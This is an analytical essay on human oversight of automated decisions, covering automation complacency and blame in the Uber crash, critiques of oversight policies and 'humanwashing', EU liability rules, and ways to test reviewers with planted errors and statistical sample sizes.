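
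The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash but also described it as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is a little odd. The board wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If so, a company that leaves one person alone with the task, on a route its cars have driven about 50,000 times, should expect lapses. But the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and the driver was streaming a television show, which is much worse than letting one's mind wander.

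Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, while Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and he said a crash was bound to happen.

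The case fits Elish's account only in part. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The safety investigators also looked well beyond her conduct. But Uber could also have prevented the death in several ways, and it faced no criminal charge. After the crash, Uber made changes that no driver could have made. It put a second employee back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that raise an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds.

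### How people divide the blame

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show whether people are biased against the human. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, participants judged invented cases in which two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. The researchers varied whether each driver was a person or a machine and who made a mistake.

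When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. This contradicts the simplest version of the crumple-zone argument, in which the human always takes the blame. But when a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the carmakers.

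If people judge office decisions in the same way, mandatory review could protect the makers of faulty software from blame. When an algorithm wrongly stops someone's benefits without review, the mistake is the machine's alone. But if a caseworker must approve the decision, it takes effect only if she makes a mistake too, so every error that reaches a claimant is shared, and participants blamed the machine less for shared errors. This extrapolates from hypothetical car crashes, and claimants may well be angrier at a computer than the participants were.

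Another study, from Delft University of Technology, supports Elish more directly. People gave the driver of a partly automated car most of the blame even for a crash the driver could not reasonably have avoided, according to IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people blame whoever made the mistake. Perhaps people assume that anyone behind a steering wheel could have done something, so they count a failure to intervene as a mistake even when the driver had no time to act.

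Both studies measured the opinions of onlookers, and overseers may see things differently. A caseworker could feel that she had little to do with a wrong decision, like the participants in the drone experiment who had no meaningful choice, even though the claimant holds her responsible for it.

### False reassurance

Naming an overseer can also influence whether an organisation adopts a system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

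Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to wrong outputs and override right ones. Green concludes that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use and shift responsibility from the agencies and software vendors to the staff who work with the algorithms.

A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court is one of Green's main examples. The defendant, Loomis, had challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, but allowed judges to use them as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it can't change a sentence. If it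 can, the court's worries still apply, and the court had little evidence that judges would correct the errors and bias.

The shift in responsibility is easiest to see in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers for not following proper procedure. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The detective did investigate badly, but the department chose to give detectives a tool that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

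Human oversight can also let organisations make incompatible claims about a system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it just a "second opinion" for staff to review. The service can then take credit when the algorithm does well and hold staff responsible when it doesn't.

The first part of Green's diagnosis now looks too broad. Green acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, but also cites evidence that an algorithm's errors make experts' judgements worse. In the Colorado trial, which came later, social workers made better decisions with a similar tool. People with information the system lacks can sometimes oversee it well. The 41 documents also aren't a random sample, since ten concern notably controversial risk-assessment tools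 in the US.

The second part doesn't depend entirely on the first. Green argues that even reliable oversight would make agency leaders and vendors less accountable for their choices. The examples support this, since they show leaders and vendors pointing to the overseer. But they don't show that an agency unable to promise human review would have rejected the algorithm. Some agencies would probably have used it anyway, with nobody checking it.

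Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the language of oversight in *Humanwashing*. They compare vague promises of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good their products are for the environment. Engineers originally used "loop" for the circuit in remotely operated machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. A person in that loop could steer the machine. But keeping a colleague "in the loop" also means sending her information without expecting her to act. Software that ranks job applicants has no such circuit, so a company can use the phrase to suggest control when it means only that somebody receives a copy.

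Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human reviewer has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. They say that if the reviewer has no evident effect, the claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. These are good questions, but an office that has never measured its reviewers' effect may sincerely believe they help, in which case its claim would be unfounded but not necessarily meant to mislead. The paper makes an argument about terminology and doesn't estimate how many organisations make such claims.

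It also exaggerates by implying that the GDPR gives people no protection once a human takes part in a decision, since only the Article 22 safeguards stop applying.

### Who pays under EU law

The AI Act places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, and regulators can fine them, but the fines don't compensate victims. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist reviewing the scan misses it too, and the patient's treatment starts a year late. The patient would have to claim damages under another law.

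In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people sue when someone's fault in developing or using AI had harmed them, but it later withdrew the proposal. According to Wilson and colleagues, citizen groups had objected that the directive protected trade secrets and still left victims with the difficult task of proving what had caused the harm. It also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that theirs had a human in the loop. Victims might then have lost the directive's help because of a human reviewer who hadn't prevented the harm.

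The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Its rules are due to apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if nobody can prove the manufacturer was careless.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose defective software contributes to a patient's injury, the damages are €100,000, and a court considers the radiologist 40% responsible. The patient can still claim the full €100,000 from the manufacturer, which may then be able to recover €40,000 from the hospital, depending on national law.

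The answer changes if the overseer is also the victim, because a court can reduce the manufacturer's liability when the injured person was partly at fault. If the software in a partly automated car fails while the owner is watching a film, and the court finds him 40% responsible for his injuries, he might receive €60,000 instead of €100,000.

A manufacturer could also argue that its product had no defect because a human was meant to oversee it. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer might say that nobody should expect software sold as an aid to radiologists to be safe without a competent radiologist. The patient's lawyer could answer that radiologists foreseeably follow wrong advice, which is why the AI Act includes a warning about automation bias.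 It is hard to predict which argument courts will accept, and their decision may matter more to manufacturers than the rule about third parties.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses or discrimination by itself. The benefits claimant who lost her income and the applicant whose CV nobody read would have to rely on national law, or on the rules against discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

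### Reasons to want a person anyway

One reply to Green and Elish is that someone should be answerable for a decision even if that person catches few errors. Elish partly agrees, calling it reasonable to hold people accountable because society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. But being answerable can mean having to explain and correct a decision, or only being punished for it. A caseworker helps a claimant if she can explain why the office stopped the payments and can restart them. If she can do neither, the claimant would be better served by knowing which manager bought the algorithm. People can be held accountable for the system as a whole without someone signing off on each output.

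People also want another person to hear their case. Green cites research in which people found algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. He also cites an argument that individual justice needs human judgement wherever a decision depends on ethics or context. This is a strong reason to let the claimant speak to someone who can change the result. It is a much weaker reason to have a reviewer whom the claimant never meets, such as the Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. If a hearing is offered only on request, many people don't know that they can ask, and the decision may already have harmed them by the time they do.

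The AI Act doesn't place duties on individual overseers, so its defenders can argue that it avoids the crumple zone, but this is true only of fines under the Act. If a supermarket chain gives its recruiter 36 seconds per application and she misses a discriminatory ranking, a regulator should ask whether the chain gave her the "necessary support", and it can't fine her under Articles 14 or 26. But the Act doesn't stop the chain from dismissing her or a newspaper from printing her name. It also doesn't replace national criminal law or the rules of professions such as medicine.

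The recruiter's protection will depend partly on what records the chain keeps. A log that shows only that she clicked "approve" is evidence against her. If the log also records how many applications the chain assigned her that day and how often the chain refused her requests for more time, it is also evidence about the chain.

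## Requiring proof that oversight is effective

A log of the recruiter's caseload may help show who was at fault for a discriminatory ranking, but by then the applicants have missed the job. Before anyone relies on the tool, a regulator could require the supermarket chain or its software supplier to show that recruiters catch such rankings. The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not clearly require this evidence. Several researchers want it to be required, and the people who write technical standards have begun to mention tests.

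### Who would have to prove what

Green, who argued that people can't reliably oversee government algorithms, proposes reversing the burden of proof. Regulators would assume that human oversight fails until the agency that wants to rely on it shows otherwise. He calls this "institutional oversight" because the agency's leaders, rather than the caseworker, would have to answer for the system.

Under Green's proposal, a benefits agency that wanted to buy fraud-detection software would have to explain in writing why an algorithm should play any part in its fraud decisions. Green would ban some uses, such as predictive policing, because he thinks they would be unjust even if the algorithms were more accurate. He would judge other uses by how much human discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, transparent tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy.

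The agency would then test whether its staff can work with the software. Green suggests starting with online experiments on members of the public, which are quick and can expose obvious problems, and then testing caseworkers in a laboratory. The agency could adopt the software only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that caseworkers could oversee it as expected. It would also need a plan for monitoring caseworkers afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

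Before using the software, the agency would have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's permission before using surveillance technology. The council discusses the departments' reports at a public meeting before it votes. US federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

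This would make it harder for managers to blame the caseworker, since they would have personally claimed that she could catch the errors. But the early experiments could mislead them. In the Colorado trial, social workers seem to have benefited from a risk score because they knew about the new allegation and could discuss it with colleagues. Members of the public reading case summaries on a website would have neither advantage, so a county that relied on testing the tool with them might have rejected it, even though it appears to have protected children.

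The proposal also sets a higher standard for new software than for the people it would assist. Nobody has to prove that caseworkers make good decisions on their own, and if they make bad ones, those continue while the software is being tested. Green partly answers this by pointing out that an agency can reform its work in other ways while it does without the algorithm.

Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", from a 2023 article on the democratic design of AI governance, is based on a similar suspicion of overseers. Democracies hold elections and let courts review officials' decisions so that incompetent or dishonest officials can be found out. On this view, a caseworker's signature shouldn't reassure anyone unless someone else can check her work.

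A supermarket chain doesn't need a city council's approval to rank CVs with AI. For companies under the AI Act, Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors could start with a checklist and run an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough. That would save money, but the answers can be clear without showing whether recruiters catch the AI's mistakes.

Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A company can usually argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. An auditor should therefore set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

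### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed in a reviewer's workload to measure whether she catches it. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags, which shows that employers can test people repeatedly during ordinary work. A missed test at an airport is harmless because the bag never contained a weapon.

If a caseworker in a benefits office approves a planted accusation of fraud against a real claimant, the claimant's payments could stop. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency, recommends a "forced error mode" in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, but only in test environments because of this danger. In one of its examples, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses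 it before the system goes live and to train staff.

A test environment shows what caseworkers can do when they know they are being tested. A caseworker might catch every error in a test but approve her normal queue without reading it. To find out what she normally does, the office has to plant errors in that queue. It can reduce the danger by inventing the claimants and making the payment system unable to act on planted files. If it can't guarantee that, AESIA's rule is safer.

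To run such a test, the office could first decide which mistakes matter most. Wrong accusations take away people's income, so it might require caseworkers to catch at least 70% of them while rejecting no more than 2% of sound recommendations. Without the 2% limit, a caseworker could pass by rejecting every recommendation.

The office then collects real mistakes the software has made, from appeals and audits, and changes the names and details. An experienced colleague checks that a careful person could detect each one, either from the file or with a phone call. If the only evidence is a document nobody in the office can obtain, catching the error would depend on luck. The software company shouldn't be the only one choosing the errors, since it would be tempted to pick easy ones.

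Caseworkers receive these files among their usual 40 claims a day, with the usual targets. The office records the share of planted errors they catch and the share of correct recommendations they reject. An auditor can use both figures to calculate whether caseworkers are poor at recognising errors or just reluctant to flag them. The second share takes more work to establish, because a caseworker who rejects an ordinary recommendation may have caught a real error. Somebody has to reopen a sample of those claims to check.

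The office still wouldn't know whether the caseworker and the software do better together than either would alone. To find out, it could hide the software's recommendation in a random half of ordinary claims, so that caseworkers decide those unaided. It wouldn't need a separate group for the software, because it can look up the software's recommendation for every claim. AESIA advises recording both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, which would supply most of this data. Experts would then judge which decisions were right, without knowing who or what made them.

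This comparison takes a lot of expert time. If caseworkers are right 80% of the time alone and 84% of the time with the software, the office would need about 1,440 claims in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per claim, the experts would spend about 1,440 hours finding the right answers for all 2,880 claims. An office could reasonably run this comparison once and plant errors much more often.

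It also has to decide when to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. Updates can be hard to notice when a company builds its product on another firm's AI model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) offer a toolkit for companies that make recruitment software. They warn that a change in such a model can alter applicants' scores, and that the model's developer may share only limited technical information. The recruiter's employer is even further removed from the developer. Planting a few errors every month would be a useful precaution, because it would test the recruiter whether or not anyone announced an update.

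### How many errors to plant

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that caseworkers miss fewer than 5% of errors. If they missed 5%, their chance of catching all of *n* planted errors would be 0.95^*n*. That chance first drops below 5% when *n* is 59 (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), so the office has to plant at least 59 errors, and the caseworkers have to catch every one. To rule out a different miss rate *m* with the same confidence, the office has to plant at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *m*) errors, rounded up.

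The last column of the table shows how many ordinary claims the office would need if it planted no errors and waited for real ones, which occur in one of every 200 claims.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed, with none missed | Ordinary claims that contain this many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2,800 |
| 10% | 29 | 5,800 |
| 5% | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 |

One caseworker reviewing 40 claims a day would need 295 working days to review 11,800 claims. Experts would also have to reassess every claim to find the errors, which would take 5,900 hours at half an hour each. Planting errors avoids this reassessment because the office already knows the answers. If it plants an error in one of every 50 claims, ten caseworkers would review 59 planted errors in about a week and a half.

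Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because even an excellent reviewer who misses only one error in 100 would miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. The regulator could allow one miss in 93 errors, or two in 124, with the same confidence. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. If they are any guide, nearly everyone would fail a test that allows a 5% miss rate.

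Estimating how much reviewers catch might therefore be more useful than asking whether they are almost perfect. If caseworkers catch 40 of the 59, the best estimate is 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 78%. That wouldn't show that they meet the 70% pass mark, but it would rule out that they catch nearly everything.

These figures describe the office as a whole. If ten caseworkers split the 59 planted errors, each sees about six, which is too few to judge any of them fairly. The calculation also applies only to errors like the planted ones. If all 59 involve a missing wage record, the result doesn't show how caseworkers would handle a forged payslip.

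The office has to be careful when applying test results to everyday work, because a test usually contains a higher share of wrong recommendations. Suppose caseworkers catch 70% of wrong recommendations and wrongly change 2% of correct ones. The table compares a test in which 10% of recommendations are wrong with an ordinary week in which 1% are.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | In the test | In ordinary work |
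|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 70 of 100 | 7 of 10 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 18 of 900 | about 20 of 990 |
| Change in the number of right decisions | 52 more | 13 fewer |

The same caseworkers improve the results in the test and make them worse in the office. They would have no net effect if the software were wrong about 2.8% of the time. The real difference between the test and the office is probably larger, because people miss a greater share of errors when errors are rare. An office that counts a false accusation as much worse than a needless rejection might still want the caseworkers, but it should base that decision on the numbers from ordinary work.

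### What the official texts ask for

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, includes a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", according to DIN's contents list. The clause shares a single page with the clause on awareness of automation bias and the start of the one on interpreting outputs, so there is little room for a procedure with sample sizes and pass marks. Even one sentence requiring companies to test for the bias and keep the results would go beyond what Article 14 spells out.

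Two other headings could matter for the recruiter. "Review of oversight assignments" might lead companies to check whether the people they chose are still suited to the job. "Limitations on residual risk", in the part on measures that deployers carry out, could, depending on the wording, stop a software company from leaving a serious problem for its customers' recruiters to handle with only a sentence about it in the manual.

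BSI, Britain's standards body, says the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The software company would therefore do most of the testing, perhaps with recruiters who have ten minutes for each application. The supermarket chain gives its recruiter 36 seconds, so a good result in the software company's tests would be very weak evidence that oversight works at the supermarket.

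The standard may also arrive late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the drafters originally planned to cover oversight in the first part of EN 18229, together with logging and transparency. Oversight now has a separate draft, and the committee still has to deal with the comments on it, though the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027.

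An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being drafted. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring of AI. It applies to organisations of all types, whereas the European draft is mainly for companies that sell AI. The German consultation ended in February 2026. Because the document offers guidance, an auditor can't easily fail a company for not following it.

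AESIA's guide describes the method in more detail than either, including what a planted error might look like and who should run the test. It also isn't binding. It says that a system "may" include a forced error mode and sets no pass mark. Its list of documents for companies to keep includes a manual describing the mode but not staff's test scores, so a company could comply with the list even if every doctor tested had accepted the wrong dose.

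The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues shows what companies may do in the meantime. They developed it with compliance and software staff at a bank, and it turns Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and the rules on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. About 40 questions concern Article 14, such as whether overseers know the risks of automation bias, whether the screen is designed to reduce it, and what happens when two overseers disagree.

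None of those 40 questions covers what share of the tool's errors the overseers catch. The toolkit does cover the software's accuracy, including which metrics a company used to measure it and how the company set the acceptable level for each. A company that answered every question would have figures for how often its tool makes mistakes and a description of the people who are supposed to correct them. The toolkit would need only one more question to cover how often those people catch the mistakes.

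The questions are still useful because a company that can't say who oversees its tool, or how an overseer reverses a ranking, doesn't need an experiment to discover that something is wrong. Punzi and colleagues also want companies to support their answers with evidence such as test reports, so an auditor could ask for the results of tests with seeded errors under the existing questions. But nothing in the questions would prompt a company to produce those results.

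### Contracts that pay out when oversight fails

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, proposes treating a firm's promise to pay for errors as evidence that its oversight works. A customer can't tell from a finished report whether the firm that produced it with AI still has people able to catch the AI's errors, and any firm can claim that it does. But a firm that promises to pay a large sum whenever an error gets through will lose money if the claim is false, so its willingness to promise makes the claim more credible.

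The sum the firm promises has to be larger than the customer's loss, because customers can't prove every failure. If an error costs the customer €100,000 and she can prove only half of such failures, the firm has to promise €200,000 for her to break even on average. Failures are harder to prove when the customer checks the work with software built on the same AI model the firm used, since both may make the same mistake.

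Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. In England, a clause that makes someone pay much more than the actual loss can be an unenforceable penalty, unless it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. Bauer's September 2026 preprint models what would happen if courts accepted that keeping capable human overseers is such an interest, though he knows of no court that has accepted this. If a court would enforce only 1.5 times the loss, the contract would work only where customers can prove at least two-thirds of failures, and they would have to prove every failure if it would enforce no more than the loss.

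The argument also contains a circular dependency, which is the main subject of Bauer's model. Judges may recognise the interest only if they see customers paying for reliable oversight, but customers won't pay extra until the contracts that certify it are enforceable. Insurers can also undermine the arrangement by refusing cover, because a promise of €200,000 is worth little from a firm that can't pay it. Bauer points to exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

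This model comes from one author, who chose its figures from legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from actual contracts. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that doesn't make the assumptions about judges more likely to be true. The contracts also protect the customer who signs them. A supermarket chain might collect money when oversight of its CV tool fails, but a rejected applicant isn't a party to that contract. Like the benefits office waiting for appeals, the chain can claim only for the failures it hears about.

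### Small firms

Langer and colleagues note that many companies lack the expertise to plan and interpret these experiments, and that uncertainty about the rules could discourage small businesses from using AI at all. A business with one part-time recruiter also can't run a trial with 2,880 applications.

Seeded errors are less of a burden. At five minutes per application, reviewing 59 of them takes the recruiter about five hours. Most of the work is in writing 59 believable applications with realistic mistakes in their scores, and the software company can do that once for all its customers. The company could also run the full comparison and publish the results and conditions, for example that recruiters with five minutes per application caught 70% of the errors. The shop would then need only a short local check. Reviewing 14 seeded errors takes a little over an hour and, if the recruiter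 catches them all, rules out a miss rate of 20% or more.

The software company's result might not apply to the shop, because the shop's recruiter may have less time or different applicants. Publishing the conditions behind the result at least lets people see such differences.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Testing overseers with planted errors requires knowing the right answer, and questions of fairness may not have one. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and that no system can satisfy them all at once.

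An auditor can still test whether recruiters are consistent. She could prepare pairs of identical applications with the same unfairly low score, and put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. Each recruiter sees only one of the two. If recruiters override the score for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, they are treating identical applications differently, and nobody has to agree on who deserved an interview to see that. The same method could reveal whether caseworkers follow fraud alerts more readily when the claimant has a foreign name.

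This catches only some kinds of discrimination. If the tool marks down everyone who has worked part-time, and most of those people are women, recruiters could treat every pair identically and still pass on the disadvantage. For cases like this, the auditor might plant only mistakes that every expert on a panel calls unfair. The test would then leave out contested cases, and the company should say so when it reports its score.

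### Reviewers who learn to spot the tests

Caseworkers will look for signs that a file is a test, especially if their bonus depends on the result. Invented claimants may have no earlier correspondence, or suspiciously tidy bank statements. A caseworker who recognises them can catch every planted error and approve everything else. The office can check for this by showing staff a mixture of planted errors and real ones from past appeals, and asking which are which. If staff do much better than guessing, the planted files need to be more realistic.

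The office can also compare the scores with a random audit of ordinary claims. Suppose caseworkers catch 85% of planted errors but, judging by the audit, only 40% of real ones. Either they have learned to recognise the tests or the planted errors are too easy, and in both cases the 85% doesn't show how well they catch real errors. If real errors are rare, the audit has to be large, so the office may have to collect results over a year.

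Caseworkers who can't spot the tests may still behave differently because they know that tests exist. This effect is partly intended, since expecting individual feedback made people monitor better in laboratory experiments. But it also means that an office can't test its staff for a month, stop, and assume that the results still hold. Caseworkers may also reject too many sound recommendations for fear of missing a planted error, which is another reason to measure false alarms. Staff should know that the office plants errors, even if they don't know when, and it would probably help to use the results for feedback before using them for discipline.

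### When a useful system fails the test

The hardest case is a system that makes good decisions while its overseers catch hardly any of its mistakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm do most or all of the deciding, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In cases between these two, he would also have people decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

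Calculating a standard allowance from someone's verified rent might fall into the first group. Accusing someone of fraud wouldn't, because a caseworker has to judge whether a false statement was dishonest or a mistake.

Under the AI Act, a benefits agency can't respond to a failed test by removing the caseworker from a high-risk system, because Article 14 requires effective oversight however accurate the system is. The agency could give her more time and better information, then test her again. It could also change what the software does, for example by letting it clear claims quickly but barring it from recommending accusations. Some fraud would then get through, which costs the agency money, but no claimant would lose their income because a caseworker trusted a wrong alert.

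If neither works, the agency would have to withdraw the software, which may leave some people worse off. Withdrawing a system that finds tumours more reliably than the doctors it assists could mean more missed cancers. A regulator might reasonably give a hospital using such a system a fixed period to repair its oversight, provided it reports the failed test and stops telling patients that a doctor will catch the system's mistakes.

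A system that passes the test may still be unjust, and Green warns that effective oversight can make such a system harder to oppose because the agency can point to excellent results. Even if police officers caught every false match from a facial recognition system, a city could still have good reasons not to want its residents' faces scanned.
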